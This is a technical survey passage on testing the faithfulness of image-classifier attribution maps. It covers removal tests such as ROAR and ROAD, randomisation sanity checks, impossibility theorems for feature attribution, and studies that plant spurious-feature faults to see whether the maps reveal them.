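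Jiang and colleagues preferred to replace the removed parts of the photograph with the same parts of a blurred copy, because this avoids sharp boundaries. But blurring leaves the broad areas of colour in place. If a network recognises cows by a large expanse of green, blurring the grass removes hardly any of the evidence.

Generative inpainting uses a second network to fill the removed region with something plausible. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, considered this but chose a fill that takes less computation and needs no trained generator. Inpainting can also mislead the evaluator, because a generator trained on ordinary photographs will probably put grass back under a cow after the evaluator has deleted it. The picture will look natural and the score will stay high, so the evaluator will wrongly conclude that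 the grass did not matter. If the generator paints sand instead, the evaluator has measured the effect of replacing grass with sand, which may be useful to know but depends on what the generator happened to produce.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and her co-authors proposed to accustom the network to the holes. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has these steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
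2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a map marks the important pixels, removing them should sharply reduce accuracy. Hooker and colleagues applied this test to 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which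 averages the maps without squaring them, was no better than random.

These results are weaker evidence against the standard methods than they appear, because the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. If a network recognises cows by grass, a faithful map highlights the grass. A new network trained on images with the grass removed can learn the shape of the animal instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide the effect of a removal, and they suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed. Such a drop would show that the grass and the animal together hold the information about the class, but not which of them the original network used.

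The ROAR paper's demonstration has the same ambiguity. It uses artificial data in which each example has 16 numbers, only four of which carry information about the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the other 12 were removed first, which the paper counts as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held until removal reached the informative four. But all 16 numbers also share a random disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, and a model that does this depends on all 16. The ordinary test would then correctly show that the model uses the 12, while ROAR would correctly show that only four numbers carry information about the label.

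ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps on CIFAR-10 was enough to bring its ROAR result level with those of the two leading methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network can infer a single missing pixel from those around it, but not the middle of a large missing block. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10.

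### Information in the shape of the hole

Rong and her co-authors found another flaw in ROAR. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show only the positions of a map's top pixels. With one method's masks, the network classified almost 80 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full images. A network retrained on images with holes could therefore recognise a class by the shape of the hole. If a map traces a horse perfectly, removing its top pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor ROAR score.

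They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after filling. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels part of the second if the mask is hard to recover from the filled image. When the fill is one fixed colour, the mask is visible, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask distorts the result.

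ROAD (remove and debias) fills in the missing pixels in a way that hides the mask. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all missing pixels together. With this fill, retraining made little difference to the rankings. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for MoRF and from 0.09 to 0.94 for LeRF. ROAD therefore omits retraining, so it examines the original network and needs about 1 percent of ROAR's computing time.

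The two removal orders also agreed better with the new fill. Across eight attribution methods, the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF results without retraining rose from 0.01 with a fixed colour to 0.58. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement was an artefact of the fixed colour, though two tests can agree and still share an error. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well. Averaging neighbours also fills a large hole with a smooth smear, which still doesn't look like part of a photograph.

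### Fine-tuning on random holes

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas. It trains a copy of the network a little further on images with random pieces missing. The holes do not depend on any explanation, so their shape gives no information about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every method being compared. To test a map, *F-Fidelity* removes only a random part of the pixels the map marks as important, and never a larger share of the image than was missing during the extra training. The altered images should then resemble those the copy was trained on.

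To check the test itself, Zheng and his co-authors needed maps whose order of faithfulness they knew. They took a map from an established method and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of it with noise, assuming that more noise makes a map less faithful. They then compared how well several tests recovered this order when removing the cited pixels. In the table, −1 means a test recovered the order perfectly, and +1 means it reversed the order. Grad-CAM makes coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer.

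| Data and starting map | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, noisier maps scored higher under plain removal and ROAR, when they should have scored lower. F-Fidelity did much better but still ranked some maps incorrectly. When the tests kept the pixels each map marked as important and removed the rest, all of them ranked the maps almost perfectly.

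The check is fairly easy, because a map that is one-fifth noise differs more obviously from a clean map than the maps from two serious methods may differ from each other. F-Fidelity also shares a weakness with ROAR, though probably to a smaller degree. It tests an altered copy of the network, and training that copy on images with missing pieces may teach it to use evidence that the original ignored.

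### How unstable the rankings are

Even with a perfect fill, the ranking of methods could change from one image to the next. Tomsett et al. measured how consistent the rankings were with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Values below 0.65 generally count as unreliable. The highest value they found for any removal test was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which the test consistently ranked low. A developer who picks a method for its good average score therefore can't assume that it gives the most faithful map for a particular image.

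The two removal orders also gave opposite rankings of the methods. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was among the best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. It gives low values to flat patches of colour, and replacing those with the average colour does little harm.

Another of their results suggests that the tests partly measure something other than the maps. For each image, they compared the average drop in score when the most relevant pixels were removed first with the average drop when the least relevant were removed first. The two drops were positively correlated for every method, up to 0.77 for SHAP. If both tests measured faithfulness, the correlation should be negative, because a faithful map should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second. Perhaps some images' scores fall sharply whatever the evaluator removes.

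Tomsett and colleagues used one small network and say their results show that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. They recommend using several tests. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) extended this approach with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates attribution methods across multiple settings.

### Redundant evidence

Removal can also mislead even with a suitable fill. The X-ray classifier recognises a hospital by either of two marks, so removing one may barely change its output, even though it uses both. Deletion curves handle such redundancy better than tests that remove only one region, because they remove regions cumulatively and eventually remove both marks.

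Suppose a photograph has four regions: two cows, grass and sky. The network gives a cow probability of 0.9 if it sees either cow and 0.1 if it sees neither. A map that ranks both cows at the top has a deletion area of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. A map that ranks one cow first and the other last has a deletion area of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7. Both maps have an insertion area of 0.9, since one cow is enough to restore the score. The insertion area therefore doesn't show that the second map misses half of the evidence. This matters for debugging if the redundant evidence is a spurious feature, because removing only one of the hospital marks from the training X-rays would leave the bug in place.

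Jiang and his co-authors studied how common such redundancy is in real networks. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations. A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of patches that keeps at least 90 percent of the original class probability when the rest of the image is blurred, but no longer does if any patch is removed. They then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability.

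A network is disjunctive if it can recognise an image from any of several small sets of its parts, as in the example of the two cows. A compositional network adds up evidence from many parts, so losing one part lowers the score only a little. The table shows averages per image.

| Network | Sufficient sets found | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
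| ResNet-50, one newer training recipe | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (modernised convolutional network) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

ConvNeXt-T has smaller sets than the original ResNet-50 but a count 18 times as high, so set size alone probably doesn't explain the high counts for transformers, even though larger sets have more subsets. Jiang and colleagues traced most of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers inside a network. Switching to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, cut the count by about 80 percent in variants of both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. They stress that these are averages and any of the networks may behave either way on a particular image.

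The shape of a deletion curve thus depends partly on the type of network. A compositional network's score tends to fall gradually, while a disjunctive network's score may hold steady until the last sufficient set is broken and then drop suddenly, even if the maps are equally faithful. Comparing deletion areas between networks therefore makes little sense.

### The smallest set of pixels that keeps the label

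Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that 90 percent of a low probability may not be enough to keep the label. If the network gave "cow" only 0.3, a set of patches could pass the threshold with 0.27 while another class had a higher probability. They instead require that the pixels alone reproduce the original label. Their tool, ReX, covers different combinations of regions and divides the useful regions into smaller ones. It repeats this from many starting divisions to estimate how responsible each pixel is for the label, then adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the label returns. This only approximates the smallest such set, because finding the exact one would take too much computation.

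On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the sets for 15 networks differed greatly in size. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4 percent of the image on average, and one ConvNeXt model needed 5 percent. Three ResNets needed about 14 percent, and three Inception networks, which use an older convolutional design, needed 23 to 25 percent. The sets also differed in location. The average overlap between the best models of any two of the five designs was at most 0.30, where 1 means identical sets.

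Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. They also discuss another explanation for differences in set size. Nearly every image that ReX tests is out-of-distribution, so a large set may mean only that the network classifies images with blank surroundings poorly. The sets could then reflect the network's tolerance of blank pixels as much as the evidence it normally uses. Even when a set keeps the original label, the network's confidence in that label may be very low.

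In one example, the best models all labelled a grey fox "hyena", and none of their sets included the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people identify the animal. The sets show only what was enough for the label "hyena". They do not show whether the models took the tail into account or why they did not label the animal "grey fox".

### Where removal tests stand in late 2026

Deletion and insertion remain standard despite these objections. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, November 2026) compares fifteen attribution methods on nine measures, using three collections of photographs and two networks, a ResNet-50 and a transformer. Five of the measures concern faithfulness, three check whether a map points at the object, and one checks whether the map changes when the evaluator asks about a different class.

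Kavak and Wachinger mainly asked which path integrated gradients should follow from a baseline image to the photograph. Recent versions replace the usual black baseline and straight path with a path from an image generator. They found the generator unnecessary, because a straight path from random noise did as well or better. Averaging over 16 noise images, a method they call Expected Gaussian IG, gave the best results, ranking first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

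| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gaussian IG, 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |
| Path from an image generator (PixelDiT) | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Expected Gradients (baselines from other photographs) | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
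| Gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 |

The top method leads consistently, but the measures rank the other methods differently. Of the 13 configurations that Kavak and Wachinger tested on both networks, the absolute gradient has the worst deletion area but ranks sixth on insertion. The last column shows how well the summed attributions of a random set of pixels predict the drop in score when those pixels are removed. Even the top method reaches only 0.207, so its attribution values predict the drop poorly, although its maps rank the pixels in a useful order.

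An obviously inadequate explanation can also have a low deletion area. Deconvolution, an early method that Kavak and Wachinger tested only on the ResNet-50, produced nearly the same map regardless of the class being explained. Its deletion area was 0.158, lower than the 0.264 for integrated gradients, although the second figure also includes the transformer.

All five faithfulness measures replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. Kavak and Wachinger say that this avoids out-of-distribution artefacts, and they cite Hooker and colleagues in support. But Hooker and colleagues combined the average colour with retraining, and without retraining their ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. The fill may also favour the winning method, Expected Gaussian IG. Its random noise averages out to a medium grey, which is probably closer than black to the average colour of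 photographs. The method would then be estimating roughly the change that the evaluator makes, much as the best map under infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator chooses. Repeating the comparison with ROAD's fill, or with a black one, would show how much of the method's lead depends on the fill.

Kavak and Wachinger used only photographs that the networks had labelled correctly. Their ranking therefore does not cover explanations of images from the class that a network rejected, or of images from outside the class that it accepted.

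## Randomisation checks and impossibility proofs

An attribution map can do reasonably well in a removal test while having little to do with the network's answer, as deconvolution did in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison. Randomisation checks test for this defect directly. The evaluator keeps the photograph, replaces the network with one that has learned nothing useful, and sees whether the map changes.

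### Replacing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation checks. In the model-randomisation check, the evaluator replaces learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same image. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from last to first, and also one at a time with the others intact. For a linear model with score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map.

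In the label-randomisation check, the evaluator shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. On new images this network does no better than guessing. If a method produces similar maps for this network and a properly trained one, its maps can't show what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

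Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using the rank correlation of their pixel values, both signed and absolute, and two measures of visual similarity. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch. The team tested a large ImageNet network and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation check. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the last layers were randomised, but a person could still see the bird in the map after several more blocks of layers were randomised.

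The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. For a white digit on a black background with a black baseline, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, so the map traces the digit whatever the weights are. Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed that, in a network with a single convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map resembles the output of an edge detector. Such a map can easily mislead viewers, because an object's edges look like a sensible reason for naming it.

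A faithful method must pass the checks, but passing them does not prove that a method is faithful, as Sarpong and Commey also stress. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass both checks, because different weights would give different noise.

### Objections to the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can determine the result of a randomisation check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may respond mostly to the digit. A trained network also responds to the digit because it needs it to classify the picture. Both networks' saliency maps should then highlight the digit, and their similarity is not evidence against the saliency method.

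They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a part of the image that a random network would not favour. In one, half of the digits lacked their bottom half, and the network had to identify those digits. In another, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed in both cases. In the second, its maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one.

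This evidence consists mainly of example pictures, and Yona and Greenfeld examined only model randomisation. It still refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They accept the principle behind the check but conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use. Their results do not show that guided backpropagation is safe on ordinary digits, where its maps still look much the same for trained and random networks.

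In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with a conflict between two kinds of test. On three ImageNet networks, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than gradient maps under model randomisation, but clearly better when the researchers covered the highest-ranked regions with blurred patches. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, and removal tests also have faults, so the conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong. Their case rests on two further arguments.

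One concerns the similarity measure. For corresponding patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the fraction is small. Noise therefore gets an excellent result, and gradient maps of deep networks are noisy. A low similarity could mean that the method responds to the weights or merely that its maps are erratic.

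The other argument is that a network with random last layers still has its trained early layers. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of activations, with every value in one at least ten times as large as any in the other. They prove that when random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group matches it at most about 3 percent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. If randomisation changes the network little, a faithful map should also change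 little.

They recommend using the check only to establish whether randomisation affects a map at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

### Repairs and current use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make the check reliable enough to rank methods. Their first fix averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the first layer upwards. This reduced the advantage of noisy methods, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

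Their second repair drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of attribution values that fall into the $i$-th bin of a histogram. If the entropy $\xi$ rises from 2 to 2.5, $q$ is 0.25. A high value counts as good, on the assumption that a random network should produce a map without structure. But the histogram doesn't record where the values are. If randomisation moved all the bright pixels from the cow to the sky, $q$ would be zero, even though the map would highlight a different part of the image.

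With this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above gradient maps, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every task, and a random map did not always come last. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether results stayed the same under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the repaired versions scored highest in all 16 settings, but often by less than the margin of error, and no score exceeded 0.74. All ten attribution methods changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all passed the yes-or-no check.

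Even that check depends on how change is measured. In *qZACH-ViT*, a July 2026 paper on a small transformer for medical images, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the map from a fully randomised network, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. Yet the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. The paper attributes the high similarity to the smoothness of the maps, whose values are all positive. The result also depends on the size of the network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that randomisation changed the maps of a ResNet-101 more than those of a ResNet-18 for every method except Grad-CAM.

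Controls make the result of a randomisation check easier to interpret. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which concerns weather models, compares the trained model's maps with those of randomised models, the randomised models' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input. If two random networks produce similar maps, the similarity can't come from anything they learned. Other researchers still score a method by how much its maps change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a network and takes the low similarity between its maps before and after as a sign that they depend strongly on the learned weights. Noise could produce equally low similarity, and the paper acknowledges that the test has shortcomings.

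The check can still rule out a map. If randomisation greatly changes the class scores but several similarity measures show little change in the map, on a task where the map should change, then the map cannot help to debug that network. Re-initialised weights can also serve as a planted fault to test a separate question, whether a person would notice the fault.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

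Some methods come with mathematical guarantees, which might seem to make such checks unnecessary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two popular guarantees do not help with many questions a developer would ask. The first is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score of a baseline:

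$$\sum_j \phi_j = s(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[s(X)\right]$$

The baseline $\mu$ may be a single black image, as is common for integrated gradients, or a sample of training images, as for SHAP. The second guarantee is linearity. If the network's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's attribution must equal the attribution its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both guarantees.

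The theorem also assumes that, for any behaviour near the image that the developer wants to consider, the class of possible networks includes one that behaves that way there and consists of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, satisfy this assumption. Part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood around the image.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a small change to one pixel would affect the score, and decides by looking at the attributions. Let specificity be the probability of correctly answering "no" and sensitivity the probability of correctly answering "yes", each for the least favourable network. Then

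$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat that trade-off. The same limit applies to predicting whether the score would rise or fall.

A toy example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a mark on an X-ray, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.5. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0.

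| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

A, B and C have the same attribution, but brightening the mark slightly doesn't change A's score, raises B's and lowers C's. D behaves the same as B near 0.5 but has an attribution of zero. The proof works in the same way. Whatever the network does near the image, its behaviour farther away can be chosen to produce any attribution. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels.

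This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce such networks. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that for suitable baselines the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the direction of the function between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and determined the correct answers by varying one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to random guessing on the three image datasets.

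The image results are less damaging for debugging than they sound, because each question concerned a single pixel, while a developer usually asks about a region, such as the grass. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments do not show how often attributions mislead about whole regions in trained networks.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not make completeness false or useless. In the toy example, the attribution of 0.2 is correct as a measure of how much the mark raises the score. It does not show how the score responds to small changes in brightness. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, since their behaviour near an image determines their behaviour everywhere. For questions about small enough changes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradient maps, which are not complete, give perfect answers, while complete and linear methods can still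 do no better than guessing.

Later proofs in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) show that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid this problem. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual is uninformative about a function known only to be continuous, unless the counterfactual also meets a stability condition. Without that condition, finding one altered image that flips the label rules out almost nothing about how the function behaves on other images.

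Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give computer-checked proofs that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete all at once. By "complete" they mean that the ranking has no ties, not that attributions add up to a score. (They also wrongly describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist; SHAP has both.) If cows and grass nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the cow, and another may produce one that relies on the grass. Faithful maps of the two networks should differ. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over 25 or more models and reporting ties. This is sensible for learning about the data, but it can hide the bug in the one network a developer has to repair.

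### Asking the network directly

In the toy example, scoring the X-ray again with the mark at 0.4 and at 0.6 is enough to find out whether a slightly brighter mark raises the score, lowers it or leaves it alone. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a method with a guarantee. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, and the developer wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and finds a real effect with probability

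$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The limit on the slope prevents the effect from being confined to a very narrow gap between the tested values. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries find the effect 92 percent of the time. If the score can change ten times as fast, it takes 57 queries to reach 90 percent. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that can change independently, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries.

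A more specific question takes far fewer queries to answer. To find out whether erasing the whole mark lowers the pneumonia score of this X-ray, the developer needs only two queries, one with the mark and one without. An attribution map can help the developer choose which mark to test, but the evidence comes from the two scores. They answer the question only for this X-ray and this way of erasing the mark, so a claim about X-rays in general requires testing a sample of them.

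## Testing debugging methods on faults whose cause is known

Checking how a network uses one mark on one X-ray only works if the developer already suspects that mark. Developers also want to use explanations to find faults they don't suspect, but then they can't tell whether an explanation has revealed a real fault or missed the worst one. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a network, so they know in advance which fault the explanation should reveal.

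### Plant, confirm, look

Researchers usually plant a fault by altering the training data so that an irrelevant feature appears with one class, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a young child. The network may still ignore the tag, since the bones also show the child's age. The researcher therefore has to confirm that the network uses the tag before testing whether the explanation reveals it. One way is to add the tag to X-rays of adults and count how many the network now labels as children. This check relies on the network's predictions rather than the explanation under test, so it isn't circular.

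The researcher also needs a comparison network without the fault. Some attribution methods highlight anything with sharp edges, so they would mark the tag even if the network ignored it. A method has detected the fault only if its output differs between the two networks.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. It easily passed the confirmation step, with 97 percent accuracy on backgrounds without animals. They then computed maps for 190 of the composite pictures with 15 attribution methods and compared the maps with two reference masks. The plain mask gives full relevance to the background and none to the animal. The adjusted mask multiplies the plain mask by the map that the same method produces for the background alone. They measured the match with SSIM, the same similarity measure as in the randomisation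 checks.

| Method | Match with plain mask | Match with adjusted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the adjusted mask, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps do identify the spurious background. But the two methods that scored best against the adjusted mask scored by far the worst against the plain one, where the other 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

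The way SSIM works probably explains this. Both methods square their values or take a variance, which leaves a few bright pixels on a nearly blank map. SSIM treats two blank patches as identical. The adjusted mask is made from the method's own output, so it is also nearly blank and matches the map almost perfectly. The plain mask is uniformly bright across the background, and SSIM penalises differences in brightness, so it matches very poorly. Neither score measures whether the few bright pixels lie on the sky or on the bird.

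The adjusted mask is also too easy to match. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, but it would find the same edges in the bamboo with or without a dog in front, so it would match its own adjusted mask everywhere except around the dog. Random noise scored close to zero, which shows only that the maps aren't noise. A better control would have been a network trained on ordinary photographs of birds and dogs and tested on the same composite pictures. If its maps had matched the masks nearly as well, the high scores would have had little to do with the fault.

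### Wrong labels, reset weights and the wrong kind of picture

The 2020 study covers three more faults. For mislabelling, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the bird and dog labels in the training set. They compared each method's map for a mislabelled training image with the same method's map for that image from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so they concluded that the maps might be of little use for finding wrong labels.

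This conclusion seems right in practice, but the maps may still be faithful. If a network has memorised a picture of a bird as "dog", the bird may still decide the answer, and a faithful map would highlight it whether the label is right or wrong. A peer reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper suggested explaining the loss (the penalty for disagreeing with the label during training) instead. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the network, look more promising for this fault. In a small trial with 50 examples, a developer would have had to check 11 percent of the training set on average.

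To imitate a coding mistake, the researchers reset the weights of an ImageNet network layer by layer, starting with the last. The explanations from guided backpropagation and related methods hardly changed, as in the randomisation checks.

The last fault was a mismatch between the network and its input. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those of a network trained on clothing. For the digit network, this comparison of gradient maps gave an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. The two maps would look moderately alike to a viewer, but their pixel rankings are unrelated. Another reviewer asked how to interpret this combination, and which class the map was supposed to explain, since a digit network has no class for a shirt. The test does show that a sensible-looking map is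 not evidence that a network is suited to its input.

### Would a person notice?

Even when an explanation marks the fault, the person who sees it may not act on it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, more than 80 percent of whom reported experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated whether the classifier was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also chose a reason from a list of four or wrote their own.

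One classifier was normal. Another had learned to identify each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. A third had trained on completely random labels, and a fourth had its last layer reset. In a fifth condition, the normal classifier labelled dogs of breeds it had never seen.

Participants firmly rejected the classifiers in the last three conditions, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The background fault is more informative because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures and the labels were presumably mostly right, so only the map could reveal the fault. With gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the faulty classifier and 4 for the normal one. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both, and the average was slightly higher for the faulty classifier (3.05) than for the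 normal one (2.81).

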